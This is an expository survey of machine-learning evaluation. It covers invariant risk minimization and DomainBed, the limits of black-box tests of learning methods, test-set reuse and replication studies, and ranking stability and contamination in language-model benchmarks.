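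The aim is a model whose worst risk over all possible environments is as low as possible, including environments that nobody has sampled. Arjovsky and colleagues connect this aim to causation with a small example. A feature $X_1$ causes the outcome $Y$, which in turn causes a second feature $X_2$:

$$Y=X_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise of variance }1.$$

The variance of $X_1$ is also $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both features puts a weight of 0.91 on $X_2$ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training relies on $X_2$ because it lowers the average squared error in the first environment from 10 to 0.9. But if someone in a new environment sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction is off by about 900,000. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $Y=X_1$ in both environments,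 and it remains correct whatever happens to $X_2$.

The general argument is that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes holds under any change elsewhere in the system, as long as the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. A relation that is stable across environments may therefore be causal.

### The objective and the penalty

IRM splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for the representation with the lowest total risk among those for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

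$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

Here $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$. A representation containing the background fails the constraint, because the best classifier would give more weight to grass in the second country than in the first.

This problem is hard to solve, since checking the constraint means training a new classifier for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself and fixes the classifier at the number 1, so that it merely multiplies the prediction by 1. It then minimizes

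$$\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

The second term is a penalty that is positive if making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment. The user chooses the penalty's strength, λ.

The theorem says that, under certain assumptions, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. The assumptions are as follows:

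- The outcome is a linear function of some stable hidden variables, plus noise that is independent of them.
- The inputs are a linear mixture of those variables and spurious ones, and a linear map can recover the stable ones.
- With $d$ input features and a linear representation of rank $r$ (roughly, one that keeps $r$ independent features), there are more than $d-r+d/r$ training environments.
- These environments differ enough from one another. Two random halves of the same dataset would not count.

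In one set of simulations, Arjovsky and colleagues used ten causal and ten non-causal features. The theorem requires more than 12 environments for a representation that keeps ten of the twenty features. The simulations had three, but IRM still recovered the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training did, usually by orders of magnitude. The researchers tried to extend the theorem to non-linear representations but could not, so it does not cover neural networks.

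### Coloured digits

Their best-known experiment does use neural networks. It modifies the handwritten digits of MNIST in three steps:

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%.
3. Colour the digit red if the label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the wrong colour in 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

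Label noise limits a model that uses only the shape to 75% accuracy in any environment. A model that follows the colour gets 80% and 90% in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. Both training environments favour the same rule, "red means 1", so IRM has to detect the only difference between them, which is how often the rule holds.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
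|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of a network that never saw the colours. The theorem did not predict this success, because an image has hundreds of pixels and there were only two training environments. The experiment was evidence that the idea might work beyond the cases the theorem covers.

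### DomainBed

Many other methods for learning from several environments appeared in the same decade, each with its own datasets and way of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to invent IRM, set out to compare them on equal terms in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their test suite, DomainBed, contained seven image datasets. Two are variants of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. The others include PACS, whose environments are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita, whose environments are camera traps in different places.

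"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares ordinary training with eight specialized methods. For every dataset, each environment was hidden in turn while the networks trained on the others, and accuracy was measured on the hidden one. Every method got a random search over 20 combinations of settings. The entire study was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks.

Choosing among the 20 combinations is difficult because the user has no data from the new environment. DomainBed tried three rules. The first picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the environments left out. The third uses held-out examples from the test environment itself, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider a valid way to benchmark.

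| Rule for choosing settings | Coloured digits: ordinary training | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven datasets: ordinary training | All seven datasets: IRM | All seven datasets: best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out one training environment | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Held-out examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

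No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS, where it reached 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images), careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. They add that the same techniques might also improve the specialized methods, so the comparison with published results does not refute the earlier work. The comparison within DomainBed is stronger evidence because every method there had the same advantages.

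IRM was clearly ahead only on the coloured digits, and only when its settings were chosen using data from the test environment. (These scores average over all three hidden environments, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% in the original experiment.) On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind ordinary training even with this advantage.

The coloured digits also show why the first rule fails. On held-out examples from the original training environments, a model that relies on colour scores 85% and one that ignores it scores 75%. Choosing λ by accuracy on these examples will therefore give a value too small to stop the model using colour. The theorem does not help, because it concerns predictors that are already invariant and provides no way to find a suitable λ from data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

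### Why the theorem did not carry over

Two theoretical papers explained how IRM can fail even with unlimited data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) showed that, in a linear model, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features.

An example with two environments shows why. The coloured digits are given a second spurious cue, the thickness of the pen. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in the first environment and 90% in the second, while thickness matches it in 90% and then 80%. Each cue on its own is unstable. But the number of cues that point to label 1 has exactly the same relation to the label in both environments, because both cues are right in 72% of images, both are wrong in 2%, and they disagree in 26%. A model that uses the cues when they agree, and the shape when they don't, is right 91.5% of the time in both environments.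 It satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower risk than the shape-only model, so it scores better even on the ideal objective. If each cue matches the label only 10% of the time in a new environment, the model's accuracy falls to 14.5%. Another training environment, in which the two cues' reliabilities did not balance, would have revealed the problem.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a more general negative result for non-linear data. A flexible model can behave like an invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and still use spurious features on inputs far from any it has seen. The training environments contain almost no information about what the model does there. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found a similar pattern in experiments, where many methods learned representations that were invariant across the training environments but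 not on new ones.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) concerns the gap between the ideal objective and the penalty that replaces it. A simplified version of the coloured digits is enough to show this gap. Let the label $y$, the shape $x_1$ and the colour $x_2$ each be $+1$ or $-1$. Shape matches the label in 90% of images, and colour matches it in 80% of images in one training environment and 75% in the other. Take predictors of the form $f=ax_1+bx_2$ and measure the squared error. The penalty is zero if rescaling $f$ cannot help, which means that the averages of $f^2$ and $fy$ are equal. Write $q$ for the average of $x_2y$, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The condition becomes

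$$a^2+b^2+1.6\,abq=0.8\,a+bq.$$

The equation has to hold for both values of $q$, so the terms containing $q$ must balance separately from the rest. That gives $1.6ab=b$ and $a^2+b^2=0.8a$. One solution is the invariant predictor, with $a=0.8$ and $b=0$. Another solution, with $a=0.625$ and $b\approx0.33$, uses colour but also has a penalty of exactly zero.

| Predictor | Weight on colour | Error in training | Error when colour matches the label in 10% of images |
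|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant predictor | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary training | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Lowest error with zero penalty | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

IRMv1 with a very large λ therefore selects the third predictor over the first, and does worse than ordinary training in the new environment. The ideal objective would exclude this predictor because its four possible outputs reveal both the shape and the colour, so a classifier could improve on it by using those outputs differently in each environment. The penalty does not detect this because it only measures whether multiplying every output by the same number would help.

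In this simplified setting, the false solution, which uses colour, appears only when shape is wrong less than about 15% of the time. At the 25% label noise of the original experiment, the same equations have no such solution, so the flaw does not show.

### Did the benchmarks test the claim?

Another defence of invariant learning is that most of DomainBed could not have shown its benefit. A benchmark can show the benefit of ignoring a spurious feature only if that feature becomes much less useful, or misleading, in the test environment. In the coloured digits, the best shape-only model is right 75% of the time, while a model that follows colour is right as often as colour matches the label. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in the test environment, the colour model would win by ten points. The shape-only model wins only if that rate falls below 75%.

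*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states the general form of this condition, which is that the spurious correlations must either reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions and used them to check existing benchmarks. They call a benchmark misspecified if its test environment lacks such a harmful shift.

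The check uses a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one. Researchers look for it by training many models and comparing their accuracy in both settings, and many benchmarks show it. If spurious features did harm in the new environment, the models that relied on them most would be more accurate in training but less accurate in the new environment, which would break the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues proved that the pattern disappears whenever their conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows it fails the check. The absence of the pattern doesn't prove that the conditions hold, because random errors in the test labels could also destroy it.

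Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the researchers applied the check to datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a suite of more realistic shifts, and that most of the datasets failed. It contrasts these with a case where a shortcut is dangerous. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, so it could miss patients who had not yet been treated.

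Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noticed part of the problem in 2020, when they wrote that in every DomainBed dataset except the coloured digits, changing the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. The IRM paper had also hinted at the outcome in the imaginary conversation that ends it, where two students decide that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding when people label the images, because people label them in much the same way everywhere.

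The defence is convincing for most of the suite, but it doesn't show that IRM works as a complete method. The coloured digits do contain a harmful reversal, yet IRM still needed information from the test environment to clearly beat the baseline there. The results of the two theoretical papers also don't depend on any benchmark. Someone could accept that DomainBed was a poor test of invariance and still have no reason to use IRMv1.

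### Failures inside an average

A benchmark that fails the check as a whole may still contain examples on which spurious features do harm. To find such examples, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They then used an optimizer to select test examples on which the models that were more accurate in training tended to be less accurate, and confirmed the result on models not used in the selection. The table shows the largest subset for which the correlation between the two accuracies was about −0.3 or lower.

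| Test set | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

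All seven test sets show accuracy on the line when taken whole. For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. Difficult examples alone don't explain the negative correlation, because the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong.

The optimizer searched for a negative correlation, so finding one is less surprising than it sounds. The sizes of the subsets are more informative, because the contrast between the X-rays and PACS suggests that the search does not find a large subset in every dataset. It is harder to say what the subsets have in common. In the X-rays, certain conditions of the lung lining were more common in the subset (68% against 61%). Most of the datasets lack the records needed for such a comparison, so the evidence that spurious features cause the failures is indirect.

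Salaudeen and colleagues discuss the opposing view that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps on the whole test set. This is reasonable for someone who cares only about average accuracy and whose future data will resemble the test set. But a hospital that mostly treats patients like those in the subset would do badly if it chose its model by average accuracy.

### The dispute in 2026

Pretrained models have made the original comparison harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) found evidence that pretrained weights leak information about the test environment, especially when it resembles ImageNet, the photographs used for pretraining. The model may therefore have already seen something close to the "new" environment. Salaudeen and colleagues met a related problem when they tested models trained on images paired with text, without training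 them further. They found strongly positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, even on the selected subsets, but warn against taking this as robustness because the models may have been trained on the same public datasets.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) extends the argument about assumptions by examining when a method can learn to remove spurious features with a feasible amount of data and computing. Its conditions roughly hold for datasets with a simple spurious signal that shifts strongly, such as the coloured digits. They may fail for subtler shifts that involve many features, like those in most of DomainBed. On a milder version of the coloured digits, with 500 training images, IRM scored 72% in the new environment, ordinary training 69%, and a model without access to colour 82%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91%, 90% and 93%. Collecting more data could therefore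 provide most of the benefit of IRM.

By 2026, the disagreement is mainly about what DomainBed measured. Its results still support ordinary training as the default when the new environment differs in the way its datasets do, but they are weak evidence about cases like the chest tubes, where a shortcut stops working. A user can't tell from the training environments alone which case applies, because every method in DomainBed, including ordinary training, assumes something about the new environment that the user can check only with data from that environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the easiest approach for someone who wants to classify cartoons is to label a few.

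## What a benchmark can show about a learning method

DomainBed compared learning methods by measuring the accuracy of particular fitted models. Researchers draw conclusions about methods from such measurements so routinely that the inference is easy to miss. Luo and Barber (2024) proved in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that this inference requires either assumptions or far more data than most benchmarks contain.

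### The model and the method

Luo and Barber imagine a paper which states that logistic regression performs well on some problem. Its evidence comes from running logistic regression once and measuring the fitted model's error on held-out data. The paper therefore makes a statement about the method using evidence about one fitted model.

Write $\hat f_n$ for the model that method $A$ returns after training on $n$ examples. Its risk depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. The risk of the method at sample size $n$ is the average over all the training sets that could have been drawn:

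$$R_n(A)=\mathbb E\,[R(\hat f_n)].$$

A method that returns a perfect model for half of all training sets and an always-wrong model for the other half has a risk of 50%, although each of its models has a risk of either 0% or 100%. A hospital about to use one model needs to know that model's risk, $R(\hat f_n)$, while a researcher proposing a new method needs to know the method's risk, $R_n(A)$, because other people will train it on other data.

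The risk of a fitted model is easy to check. If it gets 29 out of 29 fresh examples right, a tester can be 95% confident that its risk is below 10%.

### What a tester can learn by running the software

Luo and Barber consider a tester who has $N$ labelled examples and a piece of training software. The tester may run the software as often as they like, on subsets of the data or on invented examples, and may inspect every model it produces, but may not read its code. Cross-validation and nearly every benchmark comparison are tests of this kind. The tester wants to confirm that the method's risk at sample size $n$ is below a threshold τ, with a probability of wrongly confirming this of at most α for every method and data distribution.

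For losses between 0 and 1, the probability of confirming a true claim is at most about

$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tau-R_n(A)}{R_{\max}-\tau}\right)^{N/n},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest risk that any model could have on this distribution. (The exact statement raises τ slightly, by a correction that disappears as $N$ grows.) For a perfect method and an $R_{\max}$ of 1, this simplifies to $\alpha/(1-\tau)^{N/n}$. The table gives the values for α = 5%.

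| Claim about a perfect method | Best chance of confirming it with $N=n$ | Data needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk below 50% | 10% | $4n$ |
| Risk below 25% | 6.7% | about $10n$ |
| Risk below 10% | 5.6% | about $26n$ |
| Risk below 1% | 5.1% | about $276n$ |

A tester who ignored the data and said yes at random 5% of the time would do almost as well as the results in the middle column. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so $N$ (60,000) is only 1.2 times $n$ (50,000). It would take about 1.3 million images to confirm that a perfect method has a risk below 10% when trained on 50,000 images.

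The proof works by sabotage. Take the perfect method and a threshold of 50%.

1. Pick one possible example as a trigger. Define a second method that behaves exactly like the first unless the trigger is in its training data, in which case it returns a model that is always wrong.
2. Change the data distribution slightly, so that each example is the trigger with a small probability $c$. Choose $c$ so that a training set of size $n$ contains the trigger half the time. The sabotaged method now has a risk of about 50%, so the tester may approve it at most 5% of the time.
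3. The tester's own $N$ examples contain no trigger with probability $(1-c)^N$, which is one half when $N=n$. In that case the tester sees exactly what they would have seen with the perfect method.
4. A tester who approves the perfect method with probability $p$ therefore approves the sabotaged one with probability at least $p/2$. Since $p/2$ can't exceed 5%, $p$ can't exceed 10%.

The tester might find the trigger by chance while inventing data, so the theorem assumes infinitely many possible examples. There is then always one the tester will almost certainly never try. If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error, even a very rare trigger can make the average loss arbitrarily large, and no test does better than accepting methods at random.

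A simple procedure comes close to the limit. The tester splits the data into batches of $n+1$ examples, trains a model on $n$ examples from each batch and tests it on the remaining one. If all 29 models from 29 batches answer correctly, the method's risk is below 10% with 95% confidence. Although this procedure tests each model on only one example, no scheme for reusing the data can do much better if it has to be valid for every method.

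The same limit applies to comparisons between methods. With $N=n$, a test that is valid for every pair of methods has at most about a 10% chance of confirming that one method is better than another, even if one is always right and the other always wrong. The earlier sections' conclusions about IRM and AdamW's rivals are such comparisons, and they depend on the usually unstated assumption that training on other data would give much the same result.

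### Stability is not enough

A hidden trigger is implausible in a method like logistic regression, so it is natural to assume that the method is stable. This means that removing one training example changes the loss on a new example by only a small amount β on average. Luo and Barber proved that the limit stays the same if the assumption allows a β of $2/n$, which is only 0.004 percentage points for 50,000 training examples.

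The assumption doesn't help because the sabotaged method satisfies it. The method is very fragile, but removing one example matters only if that example was the only copy of the trigger, which happens with probability roughly $0.35/n$ in the construction above.

Much stronger stability does help. For a method without randomness, the risk of a fitted model differs from the risk of the method by at most $2n\beta$ on average. If β is $0.01/n$, this is at most 2 percentage points, so testing one model is almost the same as testing the method. If β is $2/n$, the bound is 400 percentage points, which is too large to be informative. Luo and Barber found no useful intermediate case, and they point out that even fairly simple methods often vary too much to qualify as strongly stable.

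A tester also cannot establish stability by running the software. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021), by Kim and Barber, introduces this kind of test and gives a similar negative result for stability. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends the analysis to testers with limited computing power.

The theorem only rules out tests that work for every conceivable method, and nobody needs such a general test. But the knowledge that rules out a trigger is theoretical, because it comes from reading the code or understanding the mathematics. Repeating a run with new random seeds on the same training data doesn't provide it, because the theorem concerns changes in the training data. Luo and Barber leave open whether a milder assumption would be enough.

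### Ten thousand models and one test set

Even a claim about one fitted model requires test data that played no part in choosing that model. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the ideal as a test set that stays in a vault until the end of the analysis. In practice, researchers put test sets on the internet and use them for years. The textbook also remarks that held-out data would hardly be needed if theory provided usable guarantees of generalization.

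Reusing a test set does little harm if the researchers choose all their models in advance. As in the finite-class bound, adding up the failure probabilities gives a margin of error that holds for all the models at once. With 10,000 models, 50,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a single model.

In practice, researchers look at the scores before deciding what to try next, and then the margin no longer holds. For example, suppose someone submits 10,000 models that guess at random on a two-class problem. Each scores close to 50%. They reverse the predictions of the models that scored below 50%, then combine all 10,000 by majority vote. Each model now agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds these advantages together. By direct calculation, the combined model scores about 64% on the test set but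 still only 50% on new data.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, consider an attack that uses the test scores of $k$ models to overfit a test set of $n$ examples. With two classes, the attack can inflate measured accuracy by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ in the worst case. Ignoring constants, this is 45 percentage points for 10,000 models and 50,000 examples. They also prove that more classes make the attack harder. With 1,000 classes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their upper bound is 20 points, and their best efficient attack gains less than a tenth of a point.

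Some procedures keep a test set usable for longer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes one, Thresholdout, through which the analyst queries the held-out data. Methods of this kind add noise to the answers and allow many more queries in the worst case, but a benchmark with public test labels can't use them. In theory, then, ten years of competition on the same images could have made the scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 almost meaningless.

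### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had happened. They collected new test images for both benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired online workers to label them with nearly the same instructions. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. The new ImageNet set contained 10,000 images and the new CIFAR-10 set contained 2,000.

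Every model did worse on the new images. The table shows the best model and an older one for each benchmark.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, since the random error on the new test sets was about one point. The remaining explanations are reuse of the old test set and a difference between the old and new images. To separate them, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If reuse had inflated the scores, the newer models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after more years of tuning on the same test set. Instead, they lost the least, and each extra point of accuracy on the original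 test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

The researchers therefore blamed the images, and found supporting evidence in how they had been labelled. At least ten workers had seen each candidate photograph, and the researchers had recorded what share of them chose it as an example of its class. From the same pool, they built three test sets of correctly labelled images with average shares of 73%, 85% and 93%. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. This 14-point spread between test sets is as large as the spread in accuracy among all the convolutional networks they tested that outperformed AlexNet's generation.

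Hoeffding's inequality puts a classifier's measured accuracy on ImageNet within a percentage point of its expected accuracy, but only for images from the same distribution. When a team tried hard to collect new images from that distribution, accuracy on them was more than ten points lower. The team could not reproduce the distribution because nobody knows exactly how the original labellers made their choices.

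Recht and colleagues admit that their argument cannot rule out that reusing the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount, because newer models would then have lost no more than older ones. Ruling this out takes a second test set that really comes from the same distribution as the first.

### A hundred Kaggle competitions

The competition platform Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test examples into a public and a private part, and participants don't know which examples are in which part. During the competition, they see only their scores on the public part, but the private part determines the winner. Because the division is random, a large difference between the two scores can't come from a difference in how people collected the data.

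*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of results for more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting across many kinds of data, loss functions and models. Participants had money and reputation at stake and submitted entries repeatedly, so this is strong evidence that ordinary reuse is far less harmful than the worst case.

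Many of the exceptions involve small test sets. In *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, Varoquaux describes a competition with €10,000 in prizes where analysts overfit the public data while trying to diagnose autism from brain images. The same slides include a schizophrenia competition with 120 test cases. With so few, Hoeffding's margin is over 12 percentage points even for a single model chosen in advance, and a leaderboard will mostly rank the entrants by luck.

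A related problem arises when a program, instead of a community, does the searching. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for a method's settings, which can end with settings that look better on the validation data but do worse on new data. This happened to some degree in about 40% of the searches. In those, replacing a single held-out set with repeated cross-validation reduced the problem substantially.

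### Why reuse did so little harm

Part of the explanation may be that the models resemble each other. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often any two of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on the same image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if models with these accuracies made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

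Similarity between models matters because scores are misleading when the test set is unrepresentative. If a test set happens to contain too many images that are easy for one model, it probably contains too many that are easy for a similar model as well. Testing the second model then adds little to the chance that at least one score is badly wrong, so adding the two models' separate chances of a badly wrong score overestimates it.

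By an exact version of that sum, 50,000 images are enough to test about 257,000 models of average ImageNet accuracy with every score within one percentage point of the truth. Accounting for the models' measured similarity makes the number four times as large. If we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, it rises to about 100 million. That assumption isn't quite true, but Mania and colleagues think the way it fails makes the real number even higher.

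These figures are for models that researchers chose in advance. When each model depends on earlier scores, the calculation has to cover every model the researchers might have tried had the scores been different. Mania and colleagues proved that the worst case improves here too if all those possible models are similar enough. In one example, the scale of the error falls from $\sqrt{k/n}$ to $\sqrt{\sqrt k/n}$. For $k = 10{,}000$ models and $n = 50{,}000$ examples, that is a drop from 45 points to 4.5, ignoring logarithms. But nobody can measure the similarity of models that were never trained, so the result is an explanation and not yet a guarantee that a user could apply.

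Another possible reason is that researchers mostly pay attention to results that beat the previous record. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 that a leaderboard that responds only to improvements can stay reliable through far more submissions. Recht and colleagues found no strong reason to prefer this explanation to the one based on similar models. Both may be true, and the large number of classes may also contribute.

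### Rankings hold up better than scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistical theory required a locked test set and practitioners did the opposite, so by the theory's standards benchmarks should have failed. He argues that they worked because researchers mainly need to know which model is better. Accuracies don't carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the ranking of the models usually does.

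Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Give each image a difficulty $d$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and suppose that the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-d)$, where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

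Harder images lower every classifier's accuracy, but a more skilled classifier is always more accurate than a less skilled one. For σ = 1 and μ = 0, skills of 1 and 0.5 give accuracies of 76% and 64%. Making the images harder by raising μ to 0.5 reduces these to 64% and 50%. The better classifier loses 12 points and the weaker one 14. Better classifiers also lose less accuracy in the real data. The researchers don't claim that this explanation is true, and it assumes that skill is a single number.

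Wrong labels also do less damage to rankings than to scores. If a tenth of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, a model with accuracy $a$ scores $0.1+0.8a$. This distorts the scores but keeps their order. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also describes a theorem showing that, when labellers are unreliable and the goal is a good ranking, it is better to collect one label for each example than several labels for fewer examples.

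A benchmark can rank two models more reliably than their separate scores would suggest when the models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models agree on 85% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 0.34 percentage points. It would be 0.54 if their mistakes were independent.

The results so far concern fitted models, but Hardt's group also tested methods. They built a dataset called ImageNot, which has ImageNet's size and number of classes but is otherwise as different as they could make it. They chose its images from a noisy crawl of the web by matching captions, without looking at the pictures. When they trained the well-known architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was exactly the same as on ImageNet, and each architecture's improvement over its predecessors was similar. Freiesleben and Zezulka say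 the comparison covered six methods. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 720. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite Shirali and Hardt, who in a 2025 study tested ImageNet models on another set of web images, LAIONet, and again found large drops in accuracy but a stable ranking.

Luo and Barber's theorem still applies, because ImageNot can't exclude a hidden trigger in any of the six classifiers. But ImageNot is direct evidence for the assumption people make when they generalize from a model to a method. It covers image classifiers that a decade of competition had already selected, and the gaps between them were large, so extending the result to two new methods half a point apart would be risky. The chest X-rays in the previous section are another reason for caution, because on most of that test set the models that did better in training did worse.

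### What language models change

Hardt thinks language models weaken this stability. The models competing on ImageNet all trained on the same million images, whereas language models train on much of the internet, and outsiders don't know what was in the data. It may have included the benchmark's own questions, which researchers call contamination, or just a lot of similar material.

Suppose that one model can answer 70% of questions it has never seen, but has memorized the answers to a tenth of a benchmark. It will score 73% and rank above a second model that can answer 72% of unseen questions and has memorized nothing. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, Hoeffding's inequality would place the first model's accuracy between 71.9% and 74.1%. The interval misses the true value of 70% because the questions weren't independent of the model, and a larger benchmark would narrow the interval without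 correcting this error.

Hardt compares this to choosing between a good student and a worse one who prepared for the exam. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. This answers the slightly different question of which model is better after preparation. Outsiders also often lack the access to the models that fine-tuning requires.

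Language models also perform many tasks, and a leaderboard has to combine the results into one ranking. Economists who study voting have long known that no method of combining rankings has all the properties one would want. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the leaderboard uses average rank. A comes first, with an average of 1.33 against 1.67. Now two weaker models, C and D, join. If they rank below both A and B on the two tasks A won, but between B and A on the third, A's average becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67. B now comes first, even though A still beats B on two tasks out of three.

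| Task | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 3 | B | C | D | A |

A's average rank is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders like this, and that the problem gets worse as the tasks become more diverse. The single-skill model of image classifiers assumes that one number describes every competitor, and rankings become less stable when that assumption fails, as it does here.

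Hardt's last concern is that models may become better than the people who grade them. Developers already use language models as judges, but these judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct the bias with a sample of human labels. When the new model is at least as good as the judge, however, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. Constantly adding harder questions is not a complete solution either. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

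### From a score to a larger claim

Most people who cite a benchmark want to conclude something that the score alone doesn't establish. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat benchmarks as psychologists treat tests. An IQ test produces a number, and the claim that the number measures intelligence needs a separate argument, which psychologists call construct validity. They write the general form as

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I,$$

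where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models, $A$ is a list of assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. A guarantee has the same structure, except that it has no measurement on the left. The table adapts their list of conditions.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model will do this well on new data of the same kind | Enough i.i.d. test data, independent of the model |
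| It will do this well on related benchmarks | Performance that is robust to changes in the data, the problem and the metric |
| It is this good at the task in general | A problem, dataset and metric that represent the task |
| It will be this useful in an application | A metric that reflects the costs of errors, and a test that resembles the application |
| No model could do much better | A diverse set of models, and data on every relevant feature |

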